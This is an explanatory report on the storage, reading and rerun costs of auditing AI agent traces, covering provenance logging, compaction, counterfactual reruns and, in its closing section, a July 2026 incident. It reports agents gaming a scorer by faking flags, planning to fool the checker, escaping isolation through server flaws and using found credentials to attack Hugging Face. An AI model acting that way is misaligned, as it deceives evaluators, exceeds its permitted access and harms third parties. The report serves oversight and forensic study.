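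Delaying the analysis saves computing time if investigators need it only occasionally. Suppose they examine one hour of activity in every hundred, and each hour takes two hours of computing to analyse. The analysis then adds 2% to the machine time of the original activity, compared with 200% for analysing everything as it happened.

Arnold required a modified kernel. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a later recorder, RR, that works with standard processors and Linux kernels and has low overhead for programs that do little in parallel. *Toward Eidetic Distributed File Systems* (Dou, Flinn and Chen, 2015) proposes extending Arnold's approach to storage shared between computers, keeping the log of inputs as the main record and recomputing files from it.

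For an agent, the model's replies are another unpredictable input, and the trace already contains them. In principle, an investigator could repeat the agent's actions by feeding the stored replies back to its software, but a replay needs every other input too. Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten agent runs that used tools from stored model replies. None contacted a live model, but only two finished, because the system couldn't supply the stored tool results. A later version can supply some of them.

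Even a perfect replay would not show what the model would have done with a different prompt. Finding that out requires running a live model again with the changed prompt, at the usual price per token.

### What the records cost to store

A token is about four characters of English text, so a trace of 5 million tokens takes up about 20 MB, and 1,300 such traces take up about 26 GB. At the 2014 disk price that Devecsery and colleagues give, that much space costs about $1.

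The runs themselves would cost far more. If the agents read five new tokens for each one they write, as the refund agent did, a run with a 5-million-token trace would cost about $67 in model use at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, excluding cache reads. 1,300 such runs would cost about $87,000.

Traces can take up more space than the text they contain, depending on how the software saves them. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) tested seven agent frameworks on the same 183 KB of material. The amount they stored ranged from 188 KB to 1,254 KB, nearly seven times the original. At the highest ratio, the 26 GB would grow to 178 GB.

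Saving the model's complete input at every step would record everything the agent reread again each time. For the refund agent, this would make the log about 18 times as long as one that stored each message once. The gap widens in longer runs because later steps repeat more history. Storing each message once and referring to it afterward avoids this repetition without losing any evidence.

Copies of the agents' machines are much larger. The comparison below assumes that each of the 1,300 agents works on a machine with 20 GB of files and that the disk price is the same throughout.

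| What the organisation keeps | Space | Disk cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the traces, each message once | 26 GB | $1 |
| The same traces in the least economical framework | 178 GB | $7 |
| One day of Arnold's recording, at 2.6 GB per machine | 3.4 TB | $127 |
| One full copy of each machine | 26 TB | $975 |
| A hundred full copies of each machine | 2,600 TB | $97,500 |

A single copy of each machine takes a thousand times as much space as the traces, and a hundred copies of each would cost more than the agents' model use. An organisation can avoid most of that cost by saving only the files that changed since the previous copy. If 1% of the files change each time, a hundred copies of each machine take about 52 TB of disk space, which costs about $1,900.

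Prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results are cheap enough to keep for every run. Frequent copies of whole machines are too expensive unless the organisation stores only the changes or saves copies only for riskier work. Without any copies, though, investigators may have nothing to restart an agent from.

### What log reduction gives up

Organisations can cut storage further by compressing their logs, which loses no information. CamFlow's standard format is so verbose that compression shrank its graphs to 8% of their original size. Organisations can also discard data that can be recomputed, as Arnold does. This is safe as long as the inputs and programs survive, but investigators then have to recompute the data.

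Other methods discard evidence. Pasquier and colleagues set CamFlow to ignore folders and permission checks, which cut the data from a simple web download by 20%. They also cite later work that reduced graphs by up to 89% by leaving parts out in advance. According to the 2017 paper, a record cut down this way is no longer guaranteed to be complete, so the people who configure it have to know in advance what questions will be asked.

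An organisation that worries about leaks might record only what happens to information from its customer database. It could then find out where a stolen customer list went. But if a misleading web page later caused an agent to delete the wrong files, the same record may be useless, because the page didn't come from the database. To find the cause, the organisation would have needed to record all the information that went into the agent's decision.

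Reduction can also remove evidence about motive. LSM programs can record only the operations that the kernel allowed, with little overhead, and Houssel and colleagues recommend leaving blocked attempts out of a provenance graph because it should show what happened. But if an agent tried and failed forty times to open a forbidden file, those attempts would not appear in the graph. An auditor would need a separate log of the failures to determine whether the agent was deliberately evading its limits.

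Agent software can discard too much as well. The tracing layer in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can store a short preview of each prompt and a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the full text. An investigator who finds a copy of the prompt elsewhere can use the hash to confirm that it matches the original. But the text can't be recovered from the hash, so if no copy survives, any hidden instruction that came after the preview is lost.

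Saving disk space is a poor reason to take that risk with text, because 1,300 long traces fit on a dollar's worth of disk. Privacy is a better reason, since a complete record also holds passwords and personal messages. Devecsery and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive parts of Arnold's log with stubs that produce the same output, so that the rest can still run, but users can then no longer ask questions about whatever they removed.

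The case for recording less is stronger for kernel events, and filtering works best before the events are recorded. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical workloads at the same time in separate containers, which are isolated groups of processes, and recorded only one. When the recorder ran only for events in the chosen container, it added 0.45% to the process workload. When it captured events from both containers and discarded the unwanted half afterward, it added 1.66% and wrote twice as much data. An organisation that gives each agent its own container can therefore record that agent in detail and ignore the rest of the machine, but the record will miss anything the agent causes a program outside the container to do.

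## Is reading an agent's record cheaper than producing it?

Storing the text of a trace costs almost nothing, but an auditor still has to read it. An AI model can probably do this for much less than it cost to run the agent. The agent's operator pays for the agent to reread its context at every step, and pays more for each token the agent writes than for each token it reads. An auditing model can read the finished trace once and write a short report.

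### Rereading, caching and compaction

An agent has to reread its context because a language model retains nothing between calls. Caching makes this affordable. After processing a prompt, the provider stores the results, and if the next prompt begins with the same text, it reuses them and charges less for that part. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that the match has to be exact, so a change near the start of a prompt forces the provider to process everything after it again. In tests of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut the cost of agent sessions by 41% to 80%.

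Compaction limits how much the agent has to reread. When the context reaches a set size, the scaffolding replaces older material with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also describes simpler methods, such as deleting the oldest messages or old tool outputs. It cites a study of 13 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

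The savings in money are smaller than those in tokens, because the rewritten context no longer matches the cached text. When Satish and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.5 on real software problems, methods that used about 60% of the usual tokens still cost 71% to 95% as much. Compacting too often can raise the cost. Summarising whenever the context reached 10,000 tokens cost 10% more than never compacting, while waiting until 20,000 tokens cost 8% less.

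After compaction, an agent may make a mistake because the summary left something out, so an auditor needs a trace that includes both the original messages and the summary that replaced them.

### A run of 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the trace, 500 written by the agent and 1,500 of new input, such as tool results. Compaction keeps the average context at 100,000 tokens. Suppose also that a fresh input token costs 1 unit, a cached one 0.1 and a written one 5.

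| Item | Tokens | Units per token | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the context | 100 million | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Reading new input | 1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Writing | 0.5 million | 5 | 2.5 million |
| **Whole run** | | | **14 million** |
| **One audit pass over the trace** | 2 million | 1 | **2 million** |

Reading the record once takes 14% as many units as the run, so seven passes take as many as the run itself. An audit may well need that many, because a model searching for one kind of behaviour can overlook another. The investigators of the July 2026 attack ran twelve such passes. For this run, twelve would use 24 million units, or 1.7 times as many as the run.

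The table leaves out the cost of compaction, which is small. If the context grows from 20,000 to 180,000 tokens before each compaction, the run needs about 12 compactions. Each time, the model rereads 180,000 cached tokens and writes a summary of perhaps 5,000, and the provider processes the new 20,000-token context from scratch. That comes to 63,000 units per compaction, so 12 compactions add about 5% to the cost of the run.

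Without compaction, the context would grow to 2 million tokens and average 1 million. The agent would spend 100 million units rereading it, out of 104 million for the whole run. One pass over the trace would still cost 2 million, so an auditor could read it 52 times for the cost of the run.

### How the two costs grow

With compaction, an average step costs 14,000 units however long the run lasts, and reading that step afterward costs 2,000. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of steps (a growth exponent of 1), so reading the record always costs about 14% as much as producing it.

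Without compaction, each step costs more than the one before. Step 10 rereads 18,000 tokens, and step 1,000 rereads almost 2 million. Over *n* steps the agent rereads about 1,000*n*² tokens, which cost 100*n*² units at the cached price. New input and writing add 4,000 units per step:

run cost ≈ 100*n*² + 4,000*n*

cost of one pass = 2,000*n*

ratio ≈ 20 / (*n* + 40)

| Steps | Run cost | One pass | Ratio |
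|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 200,000 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 104 million | 2 million | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 20 million | 0.2% |

When an agent carries its full history unchanged into every round, doubling the number of steps in a long run makes the run about four times as expensive but only doubles the cost of reading its record once. The reading cost therefore grows with roughly the square root of the running cost, an exponent of 0.5. The agents that Bai and colleagues studied carried their history this way.

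But the ratio can't keep falling, because every model has a limited context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, which an agent using that model would reach after 461 steps of the example. One pass over the record would then cost 4% as much as the run. After that the agent has to compact its context, and even if it always waits until the context is full, the ratio stays near 4%. With a larger window, the ratio would level off later and at a lower value, but the exponent for very long runs would still be 1.

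Additional passes raise the ratio but not the exponent, since twelve passes cost twelve times as much as one however long the run is. Reading costs can grow faster than running costs only if longer runs need more passes, or if each pass requires more than reading.

### The result at current prices

The assumed price of cached text, a tenth of the normal input price, was correct for every Claude model in June 2026. Cached text now costs 2.5% of the input price for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists it at 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 10% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million fresh input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

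The table below includes two charges left out of the worked example. Storing new text in the cache costs 25% more than processing it without caching, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, and OpenAI's cheapest storage rate for Astra carries the same surcharge. The agent's output also becomes input at the next step, so the provider processes 2 million new tokens over the run instead of 1.5 million.

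| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading 100 million cached tokens | $20 | $40 |
| Processing and storing 2 million new tokens | $20 | $20 |
| Writing 0.5 million tokens | $20 | $20 |
| **Whole run** | **$60** | **$80** |
| **One pass by the same model** | **$16** | **$16** |
| One pass as a share of the run | 27% | 20% |
| Passes that cost as much as the run | 3.75 | 5 |
| Cost of twelve passes, compared with the run | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |

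The auditor's cost advantage shrinks as rereading becomes cheaper for the agent. At the June prices of Claude Fable 5, the same run would have cost $150 and one audit pass $20, or 13% of the cost of the run. By November that percentage had doubled, although the agent and the auditor were doing the same work as before.

An auditor can recover some of that advantage by waiting longer for results. Anthropic takes 50% off for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests and collect the answers later. An agent can rarely use this discount because it needs each reply before it can take the next step. If the discount applies to Fable 5.2, one pass costs $8, or 13% of the cost of the run.

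Using a cheaper model saves far more. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Either model could read the whole trace for 20 cents, which is 0.3% of the cost of the Fable run.

Haiku's low price applies only if the trace is cut into at least 20 pieces, and a model that sees one piece at a time cannot connect an action in the first piece with its result in the fifteenth. Haiku costs five times as much for longer prompts, which brings a pass to $1. That is still less than 2% of the cost of the run, but a small model may also miss things a stronger one would notice.

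### Measurements from real runs

The best test of these assumptions is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers' everyday work. It analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 people used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions contained about 357,000 steps and would have cost about $40,400 at list prices.

| Average tokens per step | Worked example | Claude Code | Codex |
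|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the context, when it grew | 2,000 | 1,719 | 1,838 |
| Cached text reread | 100,000 | 194,361 | 116,623 |
| Text written | 500 | 690 | 415 |
| Input processed without the cache | 1,500 | 8,479 | 5,283 |

The first three rows are close to the example, except that Claude Code's context is longer. The last row is several times higher because cached text expires. While a developer reads a reply, the provider may delete the stored computation and then have to process the whole conversation again. The cache supplied 84.4% of the input for steps that began with a user's message and 97.5% for steps that began with a tool result. An agent working alone for days should therefore be closer to the example than these sessions were.

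Other measurements show that agents mostly reread. *TokTier* (2026) describes a public set of 610 successful software tasks in which 94.2% of the input came from the cache. The share was 96% when Claude Code repaired bugs in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). The example implies a share of 98.5%. If it is lowered to the 95.7% that Zhu and colleagues found overall, the run costs more, and one pass falls from 14% of the run's cost to 12%.

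The assumed average context of 100,000 tokens is also reasonable. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) recorded one heavy user of Claude Code, whose 54,170 calls to the model averaged about 82,000 input tokens. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), a typical experiment with coding agents processed about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new. An auditor reading each new token once would have processed one-fourteenth as many tokens as the agents did.

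The *TraceLab* figures also allow a rough estimate of the audit ratio for real work. Across all sessions, the contexts grew by about 610 million tokens, not counting each session's starting text. The bill for cached text implies an average price of about $4.60 per million fresh tokens, so reading the added text once would have cost about $2,800, or 7% of what the agents' work would have cost. If cached text had cost 2.5% of the fresh price, as it does for Fable 5.2, the agents' bill would have been 45% smaller and the ratio about 12%, so eight readings would have cost about as much as the work.

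An outside auditor might have less to read and learn less from it, because the logs that Claude Code and Codex keep on a user's computer contain the agents' reasoning only in encrypted form. Reasoning made up 41% of the tokens Codex wrote.

Whether the exponent is 0.5 or 1 depends on how common compaction is. Only 9.7% of the *TraceLab* sessions had any, so in most of them the context grew almost without interruption. But most sessions were short, with a median of about 16 steps, and only about one in a hundred was as long as the example. In the Copilot data that Satish and colleagues cite, sessions with compaction used 44.2% of all tokens. An exponent of 1 is therefore the safer assumption for the long runs that are most expensive to audit.

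### What the calculation leaves out

An audit pass costs more than the reading alone, because the auditing model also writes output. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports how many tokens four models used to find errors in about 1,000 traces of research agents. When three of the models read each trace in a single pass, they wrote about one token for every 70 to 130 they read. With written tokens priced at five times as much as read tokens, the writing adds 4% to 7% to the cost of reading. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote more than one token for every three it read, which made its pass cost nearly three times as much as the reading alone.

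The auditor may also work as an agent, opening parts of the trace, searching it and returning to earlier passages. It then has to reread its own growing context, just as the original agent did. In the same tests, such auditors used 1.7 to 5 times as many tokens as a single pass by the same model. Some of the extra tokens would qualify for the cached price, so the cost may rise less than the token count.

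Follow-up questions cost much less if the investigator asks them soon after the first pass. If the auditor pays to cache the trace, the first pass with Fable 5.2 costs $20 instead of $16, but each further question about the same text costs only 40 cents plus the answer. Twelve questions would then cost about $24 in reading, compared with $192 for twelve separate passes. To get this price, the investigator has to put the trace before the question in each prompt, so that the beginning stays the same, and ask the next question within five minutes. Anthropic extends this limit to an hour for a higher storage charge. A question asked the next day requires another full pass.

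The computing used by tools, by contrast, adds to the cost of the run, which makes the audit relatively cheaper. In the *TraceLab* sessions, an average step took 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time, so 1,000 steps would take nearly eight hours. Renting a machine for that long adds about 60 cents at the hourly rate Anthropic charges for agents it hosts. A machine with 64 GB of memory from OpenAI would cost about $45 for the same time, more than half of what the Astra run costs in tokens. An agent that trains models or runs large simulations could spend far more on computing than on tokens.

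Human checking has the largest effect on the cost of an audit. An employee skimming the example's trace at a speed reader's 1,000 words a minute would need 25 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $1,500, or 25 times as much as the Fable run. Even if a model reads the whole trace, somebody has to verify what it finds. If it flags 20 passages and the employee spends ten minutes on each, the checking costs $200, more than three times as much as the run.

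## What can make reconstruction grow faster than the activity?

The cost of reading a trace grows no faster than the cost of producing it, so an audit's cost can grow faster than the run's only through other work. Three tasks can cause this: working out which earlier input led to an action, which agents influenced one another, and whether an explanation holds up when agents are rerun. If an investigator checks every possibility, this work roughly quadruples when the activity doubles (a growth exponent of 2). Better records or a better search can often reduce the exponent to about 1.

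### Too many possible causes

*ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, 2018) gives the example of an employee whose browser is attacked through an outdated plugin. The attack quietly saves a program on her computer that lets an intruder type commands there. The operating system's record shows which pages the browser loaded and which files it saved, but not which page produced which file. To be sure of including the real cause, an investigator has to assume that a file could have come from any page the browser had loaded by then. Forensic researchers call this dependence explosion.

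If the browser loads 1,000 pages and saves one file after each, there are 500,500 possible links between pages and files, of which perhaps 1,000 are real. With 2,000 pages, there are about 2 million possible links.

Investigators usually start from one suspicious file or process and work backward. BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen published in 2003, automated this search, but the resulting graph can be far too large to use. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), provenance graphs can contain more than a million links, while managers of security monitoring products wanted to see 10 to 100.

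A single backward search doesn't push the exponent above 1, because it needs to visit each recorded event only once. The exponent can exceed 1 when the number of searches also grows with the activity. Pasquier and colleagues (2018) describe a program that checked every network transmission for confidential data by tracing where the data had come from. Each check took at least 21 milliseconds, and the time rose in proportion to the size of the graph. With ten times as much activity, such a program would make ten times as many checks, each taking ten times as long.

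The solution was to label confidential files and copy the label to anything derived from them as the computer worked. Each check then took the same short time however large the graph became, but somebody has to choose the labels in advance.

### Ways to rule out causes

Another remedy is to split a long-running program's work into units. BEEP (2013) treats each pass through a program's main loop as a unit, and its successor ProTracer builds on the same idea. If the browser handles each page in its own unit, an investigator must consider 1,000 links instead of 500,500. *HADES* (2024) describes later variants, including one that groups activity by logon session, which helps when an intruder moves between computers.

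Other tools keep all the possible links but examine only some of them. NoDoze ranks chains of events by how unusual they are. *Marlin* (2024) stops following a suspicious trail after a set time or number of steps. These limits keep the search manageable, but *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, warns that an attacker can evade such methods by staying inactive for a long time or adding intermediate steps. *ProGQL* (2025) instead lets analysts refine the search as they go, using their own knowledge to set filters and weights.

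According to the survey, only more detailed recording removes the cause of the problem. Arnold's tracing of individual bytes, which has an exponent of about 1, is an example.

### The same problem in an agent's context

The forensic research concerns ordinary programs, but an agent's context window probably creates the same difficulty. A language model can draw on any part of its context when it chooses an action, and Nian and colleagues point out that a trace does not show which parts it relied on.

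If an agent takes 1,000 steps and keeps its full history in context throughout, there are 499,500 pairs of an action and an earlier step that may have influenced it. Compaction reduces this number. If the context averages 100,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the context holds only about 50 recent steps at each action. That gives roughly 50,000 pairs, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the run.

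Older steps can still matter, but only through the summary that replaced them or through something outside the context, such as a file. If a misleading sentence from step 20 does not appear in any form in the summary, an auditor can rule out that route. Files are harder to rule out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% when the software was reset to a correct state before each bug, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

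Operators can also create units by starting each task with an empty context. If the shop's refund agent handled 1,000 requests of 30 steps each in one uninterrupted history, there would be about 450 million pairs of steps to consider. With a new context for each request, there would be 435,000.

An auditor can find out which of the remaining candidates influenced an action by removing them from the context one at a time and having the model choose that action again, without rerunning the later steps. Testing 50 candidates five times each takes 250 model calls, a quarter of the calls in a 1,000-step run. The result can mislead if a later message repeats the removed text, so the auditor has to remove the copies as well.

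### Links between agents

Agents that work together can also influence one another. The 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident form 719,400 possible pairs, and 12,000 agents would form about 72 million. If an investigator compared every pair of traces, ten times as many agents would make the comparison about a hundred times as expensive.

Message identifiers make most of these comparisons unnecessary. The software that delivers a message gives it a unique number and writes that number in the traces of both sender and recipient. The investigator reads the traces once and builds an index of where each number occurs. If each of the 1,200 agents sends 20 messages, the index has 24,000 entries. With ten times as many agents it has 240,000, so the work grows about as fast as the number of messages.

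The number of messages can grow faster than the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents sends one message to all the others, they receive about 1.4 million copies in total. Processing those copies also raises the cost of the run, so the cost of matching messages still grows roughly in proportion to the cost of the run.

An index works only if every handover preserves the identifier. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to request sensitive data. The log shows B's request but not that A started the task or how B came to use the add-on. An investigator who sees only the request could easily blame B alone.

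Even a complete chain from instruction to action may leave the blame unclear. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinating agent that told a browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated button instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, and tracing the click to the instruction doesn't show which mistake mattered more.

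Agents may also communicate through a channel that nobody logged as one. If 1,200 agents leave notes in a shared file and all of them read it, each may have influenced any other, and all 719,400 pairs are possible again. A provenance system can rule out some pairs by treating every change to the file as a new version. An agent that last read version 300 cannot have learned anything from a note added in version 301. If the system also keeps the text of each version, the investigator can see which notes were there to read.

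Without such a record, the investigator has to look for signs of contact in the traces. An index of phrases can find text that one agent copied from another, and the time needed to build it grows roughly in proportion to the total amount of text. It won't find messages that the recipient paraphrased or that the agents wrote in code. To find those, the investigator may have to compare pairs of traces, using times and shared tasks to choose which pairs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into the way agents generate text, so that investigators depend less on inference from logs.

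### Rerunning an agent from every step

To find out whether an agent would have acted differently without a message it read, an investigator needs a counterfactual rerun.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use reruns to find what they call the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction turns a failed run into a success. A model given the right answer proposes a correction to the first step, and the agents redo everything after it. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step instead, and so on.

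Reruns from every step quickly become expensive. Let *T* be the number of steps in the run and *k* the number of reruns from each step. A rerun from the first step takes *T* steps, one from the second takes *T* − 1, and so on:

total steps = *k* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2 ≈ *kT*² / 2

Rerunning a 200-step run five times from each step takes 100,500 steps, about 500 times the original run. For a 400-step run, it takes 401,000 steps, about 1,000 times the original.

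Stopping at the decisive error saves less work than one might expect, because the reruns it skips are the shortest. If the error is at step 100 of 200, the investigator does 75% of the work of a full search before reaching it.

If each step costs about the same, as it does with compaction, the cost of the reruns grows with the square of the cost of the run. If the agent carries its full history, the cost of the run grows with the square of the number of steps, and the cost of the reruns grows with the cube. The cost of the reruns then grows as the cost of the run to the power of 1.5, which is slower than with compaction but still faster than the run's own cost.

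Zhang and colleagues did this work to produce training examples for a small model that identifies the error from a trace alone. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, the model identified the right agent in 64% to 70% of cases. It identified the right step in 21% of runs from hand-built systems and 37% to 43% of runs from automatically generated ones. This method costs little, but its answers would still need testing.

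### Bisection

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, also reruns agents from every step, but lets the agent choose its action again instead of supplying a correction. This can make an irrelevant early step look important. If an agent greets a customer at step 2 and makes its mistake at step 40, a rerun from step 2 may succeed because the agent gets another try at step 40. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step from which a new try still changes the outcome.

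If a run has a single such point, an investigator can find it much faster by bisection, the method programmers use to find which change introduced a bug. In a 200-step run, the investigator first reruns the agent five times from step 100. If any rerun succeeds, the outcome was still open at that step, so the search moves to the second half. If all five fail, it moves to the first half. Eight such tests narrow 200 steps down to one. Even if every rerun took the full 200 steps, the search would take at most 8,000 steps, or 40 times the original run.

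| Steps in the run | Reruns from every step | Bisection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,500 steps | 8,000 steps |
| 2,000 | 10 million steps | 110,000 steps |

A tenfold longer run makes bisection about 14 times as expensive, an exponent of roughly 1.1.

Five reruns may be too few, however. If an agent has a 30% chance of success before the point of commitment, there is a 17% chance that all five reruns fail and the search continues in the wrong half. With four tests before the point, the investigator would end up at the wrong step about half the time. Twenty reruns per test would reduce the chance of ending up at the wrong step to about 0.3%. The search would then take up to 32,000 steps, less than a third of the number needed for five reruns from every step.

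A harder problem is that a run may have no single point of commitment. An agent can make a mistake, recover and make another, and bisection may find only one of the two. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs from Who&When, they considered the labelled cause uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own possible error. In one run, the agents looked for a web page by scrolling through an archive, then by using a calendar, and finally by working out its address.

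Two mistakes may also cause a failure only when they occur together. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent both misreads the amount and skips the approval check. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of keeping or changing the other steps. In a simulated case where two steps were equally to blame, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and an unrelated step about zero.

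The number of combinations of steps doubles with each step added. A run of 20 steps has about a million combinations, so Shah's program only samples them. It puts the steps in a random order and fixes them one after another, measuring the chance of failure each time. For 200 steps and five reruns per measurement, a single random order takes about 100,500 new steps, as many as testing every step separately. A good estimate needs many random orders, so this method is practical only for short runs or a few suspected steps.

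### Testing only the likely causes

An investigator can avoid most of this cost by reading the trace first and testing only the likely explanations. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and has a model suggest what went wrong in each. It then changes the agent's instructions or plan at the suspected point of failure and runs the rest of the task three times.

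| Tasks | Reruns per case | Reruns that succeeded | Explanations left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 9 | 17.6% | 67% |
| General assistance, mixed difficulty (GAIA) | 12 | 17.6% | 58% |
| General assistance, easiest level (GAIA) | 8 | 27.5% | 29% |
| Mathematics (GSMPlus) | 4 | 49.0% | Not measured |

Twelve reruns of a 200-step run take at most 2,400 steps, or 12 times the original. But many of these tests were inconclusive, often because the agent failed to carry out the changed instruction. In one case, DoVer told a browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that it had left undecided.

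The exponent depends on how many explanations need testing. If a longer run produces no more of them, the cost grows in proportion to the run's length. If agents start a new attempt every 50 steps and each attempt needs its own test, the number of tests grows with the run's length and the exponent returns to 2. Testing each attempt still costs much less than testing every step. It costs about 6 times as much as the original run for 200 steps and about 60 times as much for 2,000.

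In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how well models choose what to test. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from a simulated online shop. A model read each run and replaced one action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the new action and, for comparison, five times with the original one. Together, the ten continuations could take up to ten times as many steps as the run, but they usually took fewer because the models tended to choose late steps.

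The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, made 55.8% of the continuations succeed, 51.3 percentage points more than in the comparison. The differences between the models were too small to rank them, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. The comparison runs are worth their cost because agents that simply continued from a random step with their original action succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a comparison, an investigator could mistake a lucky second try for proof.

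A successful repair doesn't necessarily show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the payment would prevent the error. Either repair may be enough for a shop that wants to stop further losses, but not for a developer who wants to know why the agent skipped the policy.

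Cheap models can reduce the cost of reading, but a rerun needs the original agent because it has to show what that agent would have done. The agents in ReplayRCA were small models, and Canale and Soulis estimate that reruns with a frontier model would take 10 to 100 times as much computing.

Better agents may also need more reruns because their failures are harder to reproduce. In 210 attempts, a stronger agent repeatedly failed only three tasks, and even those runs succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on replay. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, an investigator needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

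### Restoring the original situation

A rerun is useful only if it starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions instead of a model, so that any difference had to come from the saved state. Restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%.

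The benchmark used a stream of random numbers to decide which tool calls would fail. The copies differed from the original because the saved states did not include the position in that stream. Once the researchers restored the position, all the copies matched the original. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all had the same error. The differences never changed the final result in this test, and the researchers did not measure whether they would affect a real model's behaviour.

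Investigators can check for such errors by also rerunning the agent with nothing changed. This might double the cost of a test, but it does not change the exponent. Investigators also have to keep the agent's history consistent with its surroundings. If an agent deleted a file at step 40, removing the deletion from its history at step 60 does not bring the file back. They have to restart from before step 40 or restore the file as well.

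Preparing a system for reruns takes labour too. Ma and colleagues report that a single engineer needed a few days and about a thousand lines of code to make one agent framework save and restore its states. Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects. A shop could not test its refund agent by paying the same customer 400 times, so it would need a simulated payment service.

### Which questions need which work

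| Question | Work required | Exponent if the investigator checks everything | Exponent with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input led to each output? | Tracing dependencies | 2 | About 1, with units or detailed records |
| Which agents influenced one another? | Matching messages | 2 | About 1, with identifiers and an index |
| When did failure become unavoidable? | Reruns to the end of the run | 1.5 to 2 | Slightly above 1, if there is a single point |
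| Which mistakes combined to cause it? | Reruns of combinations | None: the cost grows exponentially | Depends on how many suspects remain |

A company can find out whether customer data leaked by tracing the data, without rerunning the agent. To learn how a forbidden method spread among its agents, it has to match their messages. It needs reruns to learn which change would have prevented the failure.

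Answering questions about motive also requires reruns, but the number of steps to rerun need not grow with the length of the original run. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an error message led an agent to break a rule, and the agent's decision took five steps. Rerunning the decision 200 times with the message and 200 times without it takes 2,000 steps, whether the original run had 200 steps or 20,000. However, the investigator must already know which decision to examine.

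## What did it take to reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. On July 8, agents whose tasks were impossible began leaving messages for one another on a server that was supposed to supply them with software packages. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method, so they began looking for ways to fool it. They reached the internet through flaws in the same server, and one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined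 the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Three groups reconstructed the attack, each to answer a different question. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later technical timeline cover what the intruder did to the company's systems. OpenAI explains in a technical report how its agents got out and what they reached. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated how the agents reasoned and cooperated.

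| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 17,600 recovered actions and its own server logs | Records of its own systems and files the agents had stored elsewhere | About 1,300 traces with chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| People | Its own teams and outside forensic specialists | Teams from across the company and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike | Three investigators on site for six days, who interviewed nine OpenAI researchers |
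| Computing | An open-weight model on its own machines, cost unpublished | Unpublished | About $400,000 in credits |
| Main account published | July 27 | August 26 | August 26 |

### What Hugging Face could recover

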